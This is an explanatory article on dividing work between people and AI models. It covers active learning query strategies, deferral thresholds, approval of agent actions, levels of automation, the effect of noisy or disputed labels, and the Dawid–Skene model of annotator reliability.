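# How people and AI models share work: active learning, human-agent collectives and human oversight

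## What are the main ways to divide work between people and models?

In human-AI collaboration, people share a task with AI models, which are programs that have learned from data to produce labels, predictions, text or actions. Some people label the examples a model learns from, some take over cases it handles badly, and some check its output before anyone acts on it. Researchers in machine learning, human factors engineering (the study of how people operate machines) and AI safety have all studied these roles, with each field mostly using its own terms.

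Writers often use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of the roles. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this blurs the difference between training a model and using a trained one. When people's answers train a model, there is a loop because their labels change the model, which changes its next questions. There is no such loop when a trained model helps to decide a benefit claim, and the phrase doesn't specify what the person sees, when they can step in, or whether stepping in has any effect. For any arrangement, it helps to ask who starts the exchange, who decides, and what qualities the person needs for it to work.

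### One task, five arrangements

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared how well a model and people could check whether sentences written by a model were true. It used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. High-quality human raters had given each sentence a trusted label, accurate or inaccurate. The team trained a checking model to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about them and give a verdict. Its verdict matched the trusted label on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers, screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, averaged 75.1%.

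An organisation could use these people and this model in at least five ways.

In active learning, the model chooses which examples a person should label. During training, the checking model would use a query strategy to pick sentences, perhaps the ones it is least sure about, and learn from the answers. Theory usually assumes an oracle, an idealised labeller who answers every query, usually correctly and at a fixed cost. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes AIDR, a platform that sorts crisis messages on Twitter. Volunteers or paid workers label a small share of the messages, and the model learns from each batch. After an earthquake in Pakistan, it reached an AUC of 80%, meaning that it would rank a relevant message above an irrelevant one about four times in five. But the platform needs a continuous supply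 of labels, and human annotators, unlike an oracle, get tired.

In deferral, a trained model decides most cases itself and hands the rest to a person. Some deferral rules use only a threshold on the model's confidence, while others also estimate how well the person will do. Jain and colleagues used a simple threshold. They ran their model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and measured confidence as the share of remaining runs that agreed with the majority verdict. Where confidence was 62% or lower, they used the human raters' majority verdict instead. This sent people 280 sentences, about one in seven. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Deferral therefore added roughly 30 correct verdicts and raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

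With assistance, the person decides every case after seeing the model's verdict, a chain of reasoning, or only the evidence. Designers can also combine arrangements. Jain and colleagues gave the model's search results and quotations to the people who handled the deferred sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

Approval becomes relevant once the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions through software. Suppose an agent that can correct published articles finds a false sentence and drafts a replacement for an editor to review. Some systems make the change only if the editor approves it, and others make it unless the editor stops them in time. If the editor is distracted, the first kind of system delays corrections and the second publishes the model's mistakes.

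The last arrangement is a human-agent collective, a changing group of people and software agents in which a person or an agent may lead, depending on the task. After an earthquake, one agent might gather reports while another compares casualty figures. A seismologist might handle the claims about magnitude, and an editor might redirect the agents when new information arrives. Researchers call this shifting of control during the work flexible autonomy. The group must also decide how to form teams, motivate its members and trace where information came from.

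| Arrangement | Who starts the exchange | Who decides | What the person must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | The model, by choosing an example | The person sets the label; the trained model decides later cases | Competent, willing to answer any query, consistent from one label to the next |
| Deferral | The model, when its confidence is low | The model in most cases, the person in the rest | On hand, and better than the model on the cases it passes over |
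| Assistance | Usually the person, by opening a case | The person | Able to weigh the model's output without simply adopting it |
| Approval of actions | The agent, by proposing an action | The person, by approving or blocking it | Attentive through long runs of sound proposals, and informed enough to spot a bad one |
| Human-agent collective | Either | Whoever leads that part of the task | Cooperative, and able to follow what the other members are doing |

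### The basic measures

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being right. If 40 of 50 runs of the checking model return the same verdict, its confidence is 80%. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80 are right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident, and a deferral rule will let it keep cases that should go to a person. Jain and colleagues found their model fairly well calibrated, which is one reason their threshold worked.

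Human oversight means that a person checks a model's outputs or actions and can change or stop them. The term applies whether the checking reduces errors or adds to them. If 12 of 100 verdicts are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 8 of them but makes 3 correct verdicts wrong leaves 7 errors. A reviewer who corrects 3 and makes 8 correct verdicts wrong leaves 17.

Augmentation means the person does better with the model than alone, for example by getting 82 answers right out of 100 instead of 75. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means the pair does better than both the person alone and the model alone. If the model alone gets 88, then 82 is augmentation without synergy, and the organisation would have been more accurate using the model alone. The 89.3% from deferral in Jain and colleagues' experiment is synergy, because it is 1.6 percentage points higher than the model's score.

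### From fixed lists to autonomy in a situation

The question of who should do what is older than machine learning. In 1951 ten psychologists under Paul Fitts advised the American authorities on air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, drew up two lists. People, they thought, were better at:

- detecting faint light or sound
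- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating tasks, storing information briefly, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. The psychologists wrote of "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. Their caution was justified, because weighing evidence for and against a sentence takes judgement, and Jain and colleagues' model does it more accurately than their typical rater.

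The 1951 report's discussion of monitoring has aged better. Fitts and colleagues considered four degrees of human participation, from fully automatic control to human control with good displays, and they distrusted the one in which a machine runs the system while a person watches. People with little to do become bored and inattentive. Worse, a controller can't take over sensibly in an emergency without knowing what the traffic looked like just before it. They suggested that equipment should instead monitor people and stop them from, for instance, assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They also said that the hypothesis that people monitor poorly still needed testing in real workplaces.

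Critics have since said that the lists are static and ignore context. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, collect these objections but defend the lists as a simple theory of why automation happens, in which people hand a job to a machine when the machine does it better. That seems a fair description of history, but it gives a designer little help with jobs that people and machines can both do, or that neither does well.

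Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. At the low levels, the computer only offers options. At the middle levels, it acts once the person approves, or unless the person objects in time. At the top, it acts without having to tell anyone. Engineers of the period also distinguished sharing control, where the person and computer work on the same task at once (as in assistance), from trading control, where one passes the task to the other (as in deferral).

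A single scale of automation can't describe a system that automates some stages of a task more than others. A fact-checking system, for example, might automate the search completely and leave the verdict to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore set separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment on a control task in which the effects of automation differed by stage. Performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and improved people's grasp of the situation, though performance rose only slightly. Shneiderman (2020) treats human control and automation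 as two dimensions, so a design can aim for a high level of both. A fact-checker might let the model do all the searching while an editor decides which sources count and can reverse any verdict.

Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, argue that autonomy results from the system, the task and the situation together, and is not a property of the system itself. The same fact-checking model could work alone on the boiling points of metals but need constant help with rumours during a flood. They add that automated help changes the work it is meant to relieve, much as an adult whose five-year-old helps with the dishes stops washing and starts supervising. Their essay does not test these claims, but it introduces an experiment with a block-moving game in which giving the software teammate more autonomy sometimes made it harder to follow and made coordination more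 likely to fail.

The newest of these schemes keeps autonomy as a design choice and adds a second one. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asks how independently the AI system works (autonomy) and how often it acts without waiting for a person (initiative). Crossing the two gives four patterns:

- Instruction has low autonomy and low initiative. A fact-checker who cannot yet put the method into words tries out prompts and revises them.
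- Delegation has high autonomy and low initiative. The fact-checker hands over a well-understood batch of sentences and verifies a sample of the results.
- Assistance has low autonomy and high initiative. A tool inside the editor's software flags doubtful claims as the editor types. This is narrower than the general sense of assistance, which includes help that the person requests.
- Co-creation has high autonomy and high initiative. Person and AI system both propose lines of inquiry, and the person has to work to keep ownership of the result.

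Weiss derives the four patterns by reasoning and illustrates them with example workflows, but he does not measure whether they improve anyone's work. He claims at the start that people and AI systems perform better together than alone. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues summarise the review's main result as showing that combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two parties working alone. Weiss's patterns keep the person in charge throughout, which leaves no obvious place for active learning or deferral, where the model selects the work and a person supplies the answer.

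### What the designs assume about the person

Weiss states that his patterns are for domain experts who can judge the output. Most designs leave such conditions unstated. Together, the five arrangements assume seven things about the person: that they are available, attentive, competent, independent of the model's answer, cheap at a known price, cooperative, and unchanging over time.

Even in a well-funded study, raters can be less available and slower than planned. For a second wave of ten experiments, Jain and colleagues sought 256 hours of rating per experiment but received about 185 on average, because each experiment had only around 80 active raters. Raters also slowed from 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave to 14.2 in the second, where they saw only sentences on which the model was less sure and usually had to read some model output as well. These figures don't show how much of the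 slowdown came from harder sentences and how much from extra reading. At the second wave's rate, collecting the same number of ratings would take about three-quarters more hours than a budget based on the first wave would allow.

A person's competence depends on which cases they receive. Jain and colleagues' raters were worse than the model overall but better on the 280 sentences it deferred, and only the second comparison matters for deferral. Even a competent person may not pay attention. An expert who has approved ninety-nine sound corrections may barely read the hundredth. A competent person may also not cooperate, since a worker paid per label can earn more by guessing than by searching the web.

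A person's judgement is independent when it does not simply follow the model's. In Jain and colleagues' study, deferral improved accuracy partly because people's accuracy fell less than the model's on the sentences where the model was unsure. Showing people the model's answer first puts this gain at risk because they may over-rely on the model and accept wrong answers. Giving people more time seems to reduce over-reliance. In experiments by Rastogi and colleagues that Domfeh and Dancy review, people disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

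The assumption that people stay the same is the easiest to overlook, because a single-session experiment cannot test it. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters for a third wave, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations that had helped them earlier no longer made a significant difference.

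## How does a model choose which examples to send to a person?

Active learning starts before the model performs well. In the sentence-checking task, suppose an organisation has 10,000 unlabelled sentences and enough money to label 500 of them as accurate, inaccurate or unverifiable. It could have someone label 500 randomly chosen sentences, which researchers call passive learning. An active learner has to beat that baseline, either by reaching the same accuracy with fewer labels or by reaching a higher accuracy with the same number.

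Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the usual set-up, in which the model draws its questions from a pool of real examples:

1. A person labels a small starting set, perhaps 20 sentences, and the team trains a model on it.
2. The model scores every sentence left in the pool by how useful its label is likely to be. The scoring rule is the query strategy.
3. The person labels the sentence with the best score, or a batch of them.
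4. The team adds the new labels to the training set and retrains the model, which changes all the scores.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 until it decides to stop.

A project's budget often determines when labelling stops. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP, the computer analysis of human language) and collected details of 33 recent projects with human labellers. The team stopped when the budget ran out in 39% of these projects, and after testing the model on a separate set of trusted labels in 30%. Only 12% used an algorithmic stopping rule.

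Some early active learning systems invented their own examples instead of drawing them from a pool. Settles describes a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang with handwritten characters, in which many of the invented images were hybrids that no person could recognise. Invented examples suit tasks where the labels come from something other than a person, such as a laboratory experiment. In 2004 King and colleagues built a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast, and it spent a hundredth as much on materials as a robot that chose experiments at random.

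When a model selects examples from a pool, the gain in accuracy can be large even with few queries. Settles reports a test in which a model classified 2,000 messages from internet discussion groups as being about baseball or hockey. After 30 queries, selecting the posts the model was least certain about gave 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for selecting posts at random.

### Three measures of uncertainty

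Uncertainty sampling means asking a person about the examples the model is least certain of. Three measures of uncertainty are common. Here, P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for example x, and y₁ and y₂ are its most probable and second most probable labels.

- **Least confidence** picks the example with the highest value of 1 − P(y₁ | x).
- **Margin** picks the example with the lowest value of P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x).
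- **Entropy** picks the example with the highest value of −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x), summed over all the labels.

When there are only two labels, all three pick the example whose probability is closest to 50%. With three labels they can disagree, as they do for these two sentences:

| Sentence | Probabilities (accurate, inaccurate, unverifiable) | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
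| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 |

Margin picks sentence A because its top two labels are almost tied. Least confidence and entropy pick sentence B because its best label is weaker and its probabilities are more evenly spread. A label for A would help the model distinguish accurate from inaccurate sentences, while for B the model has barely learned to distinguish the three labels at all. Margin therefore seems to suit a team that wants as few wrong verdicts as possible, and entropy one that cares about the whole set of probabilities. Experiments comparing the measures have had mixed results.

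All three depend on the model's probabilities matching how often it is right. A badly calibrated model that assigns 99% probability to a wrong verdict will not send that example to a person.

### Problems that uncertainty sampling leaves

A model may give an answer high confidence only because training produced one of many possible models that fit the labels so far. To address this, query by committee trains several models on the same labels and sends a person the example on which they disagree most. According to Settles, committees of two or three models have worked well. Vote entropy, one measure of disagreement, applies the entropy formula to the models' votes, so a 3–2 split scores higher than a 4–1 split.

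Another measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each member's probabilities are from the committee's average. Suppose two models both give a sentence a 50% chance of being accurate. They agree, so the divergence is 0, and the sentence may just be ambiguous. If one model gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the divergence is 0.53 bits, and a label would be evidence against one of them. Uncertainty sampling based on the average probability would treat the two cases the same.

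Even a disputed example may teach the model little about the rest of the pool. Expected error reduction estimates the benefit directly. For each candidate, the program tries every possible label, retrains the model as if that label were true, and estimates the retrained model's error on the remaining pool. It then picks the example with the lowest value of

Σ P(y | x) × (estimated error after adding x with label y),

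again summed over all the labels. With 10,000 sentences and three labels, this takes about 30,000 rounds of retraining to choose a single query. Settles thinks it may be the most expensive strategy of all. Some researchers make it affordable by scoring only a sample of the pool or by using approximate training.

Density weighting is a cheaper way to deal with one common failure, which is that uncertainty sampling tends to pick outliers. A garbled sentence can be highly uncertain, yet labelling it does nothing for the thousands of ordinary ones. The score becomes

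uncertainty of x × (average similarity of x to the pool)^β,

where a larger β gives more weight to being typical. With β = 1, a garbled sentence with uncertainty 0.9 and average similarity 0.1 scores 0.09. An ordinary sentence with uncertainty 0.6 and similarity 0.5 scores 0.30, so it goes to the person first.

Retraining after every label is slow, and several people may be labelling at once, so teams often send out examples in batches. But the 50 highest-scoring sentences might include 20 near-copies of one news agency report, and a single label would do for all of them. Batch strategies therefore accept some less uncertain examples to get more variety, for example by clustering the uncertain sentences and taking one from each cluster. Teams can take some time over this, since more than half of the practitioners who answered Romberg and colleagues' question on waiting would accept a day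 between rounds.

### Why choosing examples can save labels

The saving is easiest to see in a much simpler task. Suppose the examples are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each example's label is 0 if it is below some unknown threshold and 1 if it is above. The learner must estimate the threshold closely enough to mislabel at most 1% of examples.

When the numbers to label are chosen at random, the labels show only that the threshold lies between the highest number labelled 0 and the lowest number labelled 1. Locating the threshold to within about 1% takes about 100 labels, because 100 random numbers leave gaps of about 1% on average. An active learner can use binary search instead. It first sends 0.5 to be labelled. If the label is 0, the threshold must be higher, so it sends 0.75 next. Each label halves the remaining range, so seven labels narrow it to 1/128, or about 0.8%.

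In general, if ε is the permitted error, passive learning needs about 1/ε labels and binary search needs about log₂(1/ε). For an error of 0.1%, that is about 1,000 labels compared with 10. Researchers call this an exponential saving. However, binary search requires every answer to be correct. If the threshold is 0.7 and the person wrongly answers 1 for the number 0.5, the search moves into the lower half and can no longer find the threshold.

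*Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) explains how the idea extends to richer tasks. The learner considers every classifier that fits the labels so far and asks only about examples on which those classifiers disagree. When they all agree, the learner can work out the label without asking.

In some tasks, choosing which examples to label helps little at first. Suppose the label is 1 only inside an interval that covers 1% of the range. Until the model queries a point in the interval, every answer is 0 and rules out very little. Finding such a point takes about 100 queries, no better than random labelling. The model can then use binary search to find both ends of the interval quickly.

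Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, give an algorithm for yes-or-no classification that uses close to the fewest queries possible for whichever task it faces. It exceeds that minimum by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. The guarantee covers some noise, provided that the permitted extra error is large enough compared with the error of the best candidate. However, the running time grows with the number of candidates, so the method is a poor fit for neural networks, which have an enormous number of them.

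### How noisy labels reduce the saving

The kind of noise in the data determines whether the saving in labels remains. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) summarises three results that go back to work by Kääriäinen in 2006.

Active learning still reduces the number of labels needed exponentially if each label is wrong independently, with a probability safely below one half, and the best possible classifier is among the candidates. The learner can collect several labels around each point and take the majority.

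If the noise in people's labels can take any form, active learning may not reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the pool consists of one sentence, which people label accurate either 51% or 49% of the time. Finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, where ε is the distance from 50%. Here ε is 0.01, so it takes on the order of 10,000 labels. No query strategy can reduce that number, because there is only one sentence to ask about.

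Even when every label is correct, the number of labels needed can grow at the same 1/ε² rate if none of the candidate classifiers matches the truth. This may be the most worrying of the three results, because few practitioners can know that their type of model includes a correct classifier.

Many real tasks lie between these extremes. Price and Zhou cite a lower bound of about d × η²/ε² queries, where d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the set of candidates is, η is the error rate of the best candidate, and ε is the extra error that the learner may add. If the best candidate errs on 1% of cases and the learner may add one percentage point, η²/ε² is 1, and noise hardly matters. The ratio rises to 100 if the best candidate errs on 10% of cases, and to 10,000 if the learner may then add only a tenth of a percentage point.

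For a long time it was unclear whether active learning always had an advantage over passive learning under noise. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) showed that it does, except at extreme settings, for a well-studied type of noise in which highly ambiguous examples are limited in number. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved it without that restriction. The main term in the number of labels active learning needs is passive learning's main term multiplied by a factor proportional to η, the best candidate's error rate. Ignoring constants, active learning would need about a twentieth as many labels if the best candidate errs on 5% of cases. If it errs on nearly half, as in the example of the single sentence, the advantage mostly disappears. This guarantee is weaker than binary search's, because halving the permitted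 extra error still quadruples the main term for both kinds of learning.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy recover the exponential reduction in labels by letting the classifier abstain. They count each abstention as 0.49 of an error, slightly less than the average of 0.5 for a random guess. For the threshold task, the number of labels then grows only with the square of log(1/ε), whatever the noise. But the bound also includes a factor of 1/p², where p is the difference between 0.5 and the abstention penalty. Here p is 0.01, so that factor is 10,000, and we can infer little from the result about a project limited to 500 labels. Somebody also has to decide the cases on which the classifier abstains, so some of the work moves from training to everyday use.

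### What goes wrong in practice

Hanneke wrote in a 2014 book that active learning had succeeded in many applications but brought no benefit in just as many, and that it sometimes did worse than labelling randomly chosen examples. Three problems help to explain these failures.

A model has to choose its first queries when it has seen almost no labelled examples, so its probabilities are unreliable. This is called the cold start problem, and rare classes make it worse. If one document in 1,000 is relevant, a person who labels 1,000 random documents will find about one relevant document. In a comment on Hsu and Langford's blog post *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, a practitioner with this problem described a workaround. The team found its first relevant documents by hand, using search or clustering, then labelled the documents that the classifier was most certain were relevant,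 which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. The practitioner said this tended to work well but had no theory to explain it.

Actively choosing examples causes sampling bias. The training set contains too many borderline cases and may miss whole regions of the pool. If a fact-checking model becomes wrongly confident about sentences containing sports results, it stops sending them to a person, so no labels correct its mistakes.

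Hsu and Langford correct for sampling bias by selecting examples at random, with a higher chance for those that would help to separate the leading candidate classifiers. Each selected example counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a sentence with a 10% chance counts as ten sentences and one with a 50% chance counts as two. On average, the weighted set matches the pool. Hsu and Langford declared a "theory victory" but added that a real victory would depend on people using the method. Sampling bias is still a problem, and for 15% of the recent projects in Romberg and colleagues' survey, respondents named it as a reason why active learning was less effective.

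A commenter on the same post recommends a simpler safeguard, setting aside a small random sample for testing and calibration. Another commenter, who worked with paid editors, added random examples to every round and examined the results before starting the next. Ten rounds could take ten employees ten working days, and the commenter did not want to discover on the last day that the original assumptions were wrong.

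The third problem appears when a team replaces its model. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019) tested standard query strategies on two language tasks, classifying texts and tagging words. They let one model choose the training examples, then trained a different model on them. The second model often did worse than it would have done with a random sample of the same size. They write that "Annotated data often outlives models", so a team that uses active learning to save on labels this year may end up with a worse model when it upgrades.

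Later work makes this problem look less serious for language models of similar design. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) found that, on most datasets, passing the data from one pre-trained transformer to another worked for some combinations and failed for others, but they judged it generally reasonable. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, so this finding would apply to many model upgrades today.

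Lowell and colleagues also found that the benefit of a given strategy varied considerably across datasets and subject areas. A team can't easily check whether a strategy is helping its own project, because it would need to label a random sample for comparison. That would use up some of the labelling it hoped to avoid, and in the study an early lead over random labelling didn't reliably last.

### What language models have changed

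Because large language models have already learned from huge amounts of text, a team can now describe a task in a sentence and use the model's answers straight away, without labelling any examples. Many people still find that a lack of labelled data limits them. Romberg and colleagues' survey was completed by 144 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 138 who had at some point lacked labelled data, 94% agreed that it remains a limiting factor. Only 30% saw training data written by generative AI as a workable solution for their own tasks.

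Active learning is still used, but far from universally. In one survey, 63 of the 120 respondents who had tried a computational method for coping with a shortage of labels had used active learning. Among those who hadn't used it, 49% said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected it to take too much work to set up, and 25% had never heard of it. Only 14% doubted that it worked. These figures probably overstate its popularity, because the survey team had emailed 601 people who had published on active learning. Respondents considered 91% of the 33 recent projects successful, but they considered active learning effective in only 67%. Neither figure comes from a comparison with random labelling.

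Only two of those projects used a model with a billion parameters or more. Romberg and colleagues also count smaller models, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, as large language models. Uncertainty sampling was still the most common query strategy. Small models are practical here because a team has to retrain the model after every round, and small models trained on the task often perform nearly as well as larger ones. Their earlier training on general text also eases the cold start, since they have already learned something about the language when the first labels arrive.

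Larger models may matter more as a replacement for the person. Romberg and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 that use a language model instead of a person to label examples, including one by Kholodna and colleagues on languages with little labelled data. Such labels are cheap, but researchers disagree about how reliable they are. Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that using language models as annotators led to incorrect statistical conclusions in over a third of cases.

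Theory also suggests caution about using language models as annotators. Active learning can still need exponentially fewer labels when annotation errors are independent, but a language model's errors probably aren't. A model that misreads irony is likely to misread it throughout the pool, and asking it again won't correct the error. The most common prediction in the survey, with eight mentions, was that language models would do part of the annotation. A team could let the model label the easy examples and send the doubtful ones to a person, which amounts to deferral during training.

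A language model can also choose the examples. Bayer and Reuter's ActiveLLM (2024) uses one to run active learning for text tasks with very few labels. Li and colleagues (2024) use one to plan the order of training examples for text summarisation. Because a language model is already trained on text, it can make sensible choices before any labels exist, so this approach could help most at the cold start. None of the projects in the survey had adopted it.

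There are still few measurements of how many labels these methods save. Romberg and colleagues know of few direct comparisons between older models and language models in active learning. They cite one, by Romberg and Escher (2022), in which language models could halve the manual effort. They also cite Ghose and Nguyen (2024) for the risk that a poorly chosen set-up can do worse than labelling randomly chosen examples. Practitioners complained that they could not estimate the saving before starting. Published results offer limited help, because most come from simulations in which the labels already exist and a program reveals each one on request. These simulations measure how many labels a strategy needs, but not how long a person would take to produce them.

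## What does active learning assume about the person who answers?

Simulations of active learning usually rely on an almost perfect oracle. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, list four assumptions: the oracle is never wrong, always answers, is the only one, and either charges nothing or always charges the same. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, add that each query is for the class of one example, so the person can only give labels. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out the even more basic assumption that every example has one true label.

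### When more than one label is reasonable

Half of a population may find a social media post hateful while the other half doesn't, without either half having misread it. Gruber and colleagues call such reasonable differences human label variation and distinguish them from annotation errors, though one set of labels can contain both. Annotators disagree about hate speech and sentiment, but also on tasks that sound objective, such as identifying a word's part of speech.

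Uncertainty sampling works badly for posts that half of people consider hateful and half do not. A model that has learned the population's view perfectly will give such a post a 50% chance of being hateful, which produces the highest possible entropy for two labels. Uncertainty sampling will therefore keep requesting labels for similar posts, although the model has little left to learn about them.

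Gruber and colleagues describe a fix by Baumler and colleagues (2023), who train a second model before active learning starts to predict how much annotators will disagree about each post. They then ask annotators to label the posts where the predicted disagreement and the main model's uncertainty differ most. For the divided post, the entropy is 1 bit for both people and the model, so the difference is 0. Suppose 95% of people would call another post harmless, but the main model gives that label a probability of only 60%. The entropy is then 0.29 bits for people and 0.97 bits for the model. The difference is 0.68 bits, so this post is labeled first, whereas uncertainty sampling would have picked the divided post.

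The second model needs some posts that several people have already labelled. With 500 labels, a team could get one opinion on each of 500 posts or five opinions on each of 100. The choice of annotators also matters, because if a post contains a slur against a small minority, five random annotators may include nobody from that group. Van der Meer and colleagues (2024) therefore choose annotators to cover a range of views.

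Teams still have to tell a minority view from a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) collected explanations along with the labels, then added a second round of judgements about whether they were valid. This seems safer than inferring from disagreement alone that a task is subjective. Gruber and colleagues note that this inference is somewhat circular, because people also use a task's supposed subjectivity to decide how much disagreement is legitimate. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments on how much it would improve an active learner.

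### What wrong answers do to a binary search

Other questions have one right answer, and people sometimes get it wrong. In the threshold task from the previous section, binary search needed seven correct answers to locate a threshold to within 1%. If the annotator gets 10% of answers wrong, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or 48%.

Asking three people at each step and taking the majority answer raises the chance that the step is correct from 90% to 97.2%. The majority is right if all three people are right (0.9³ = 0.729) or exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243). The chance of seven correct steps rises to 0.972⁷, or 82%, but this takes 21 labels instead of seven.

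This calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. If a badly worded instruction misleads all three people in the same way, the second and third answers add nothing. The team then pays for 21 labels and still has only a 48% chance of getting all seven steps right.

The error rate also depends on the question. Herde and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where telling a 1 from a 7 is often harder than telling a 1 from an 8. A model is likely to be less certain about the same pair, so uncertainty sampling will pick the ambiguous 1s and 7s. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) assumes that the chance of a wrong label rises with the model's entropy and falls with the labeller's accuracy. It cites Du and Ling (2010) for the claim that people make more errors on examples about which a model is uncertain. The match between human error and model uncertainty can't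 be exact, especially early in training, when a model may be uncertain about examples that anyone would find easy.

A test on randomly chosen examples can miss this problem. In the threshold task, the first four queries narrow the range to 1/16 of the line, and the last three fall within that range. Suppose an annotator errs on 22% of numbers in that range and on 1% elsewhere. The annotator's error rate would be only 2.3% on random numbers, but would average 10% on the seven numbers that binary search selects.

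The best way to spend extra labels depends on where the errors are:

| People asked | Labels | All seven steps right if errors are 10% everywhere | All seven steps right if errors cluster near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each step | 7 | 48% | 46% |
| Three at each step | 21 | 82% | 67% |
| One at each of the first four steps, five at each of the last three | 19 | 64% | 76% |
| Five at each step | 35 | 94% | 79% |

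When errors cluster near the threshold, 19 well-placed labels do better than 21 evenly spread ones. A team should therefore seek most of its second opinions on borderline examples.

It is less clear how much clustered errors harm active learning on real data. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) trained a simple classifier on three public datasets, about breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. Each run began with 20 correct labels and ended with 120 labels in total. With no errors, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the run. Uy then flipped between 2.5% and 30% of the labels after the first 20, either uniformly at random or more often near the boundary between the classes.

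On the tumour data, clustered errors reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about 0.8 to 1.3 points more than uniform errors did, at six of the eight error rates. The other two datasets showed no reliable difference, and the average advantage never became negative on any of the three. When Uy matched the average share of wrong labels that the learner collected, clustered errors did no detectable extra harm, and at two error rates on the telescope data they did less harm than uniform ones. This suggests that the main risk is collecting more wrong labels, which second opinions can reduce. But Uy's simulated errors were independent, and every example had less than a 45% chance of getting a wrong label. Real annotators may share a misunderstanding and get most examples of one kind wrong.

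Sayin, Krivosheev and colleagues (2021), in *A review and experimental analysis of active learning over crowdsourced data*, tested query strategies on labels from real online workers. They found that conclusions from studies without crowd labels did not reliably hold for these labels. Methods that learn their own query strategy from earlier tasks had been effective in many other settings, but they weren't the best here. They suspect that wrong labels harm the model's calibration, which would also harm any strategy that uses its probabilities. Strategies that pick typical examples have a different weakness when labels are few, because the learner may treat one mislabelled example as representative of all its neighbours (*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, 2025).

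### Estimating how reliable each person is

Majority voting gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. Dawid and Skene's model, published in 1979, estimates each annotator's errors from the labels themselves. For annotator k, let πₖ(j, l) be the probability of answering l when the true label is j. If the annotators answer l₁, l₂ and so on, the probability that the true label is j is proportional to

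p(j) × π₁(j, l₁) × π₂(j, l₂) × …,

where p(j) is the share of all examples whose true label is j.

Suppose half of all sentences are accurate, and one fact-checker is right 95% of the time while two others are right 60% of the time. The first calls a sentence accurate and the other two call it inaccurate. The product is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 for accurate and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for inaccurate, omitting p(j), which is one half in both cases and cancels. The sentence therefore has an 89% chance of being accurate, even though two of the three fact-checkers called it inaccurate.

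No one knows the annotators' error rates at the start, so the method estimates them in stages:

1. It takes the majority label for each example as a provisional truth.
2. It counts how often each annotator gives each answer for each provisional true label.
3. It uses those rates in the formula to recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, now counting with probabilities instead of majority labels, until the results settle.

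The model keeps a separate rate for each true label, so it can detect bias as well as carelessness. If a worker calls nearly everything accurate, an "accurate" from them is weak evidence, but a rare "inaccurate" may be strong evidence.

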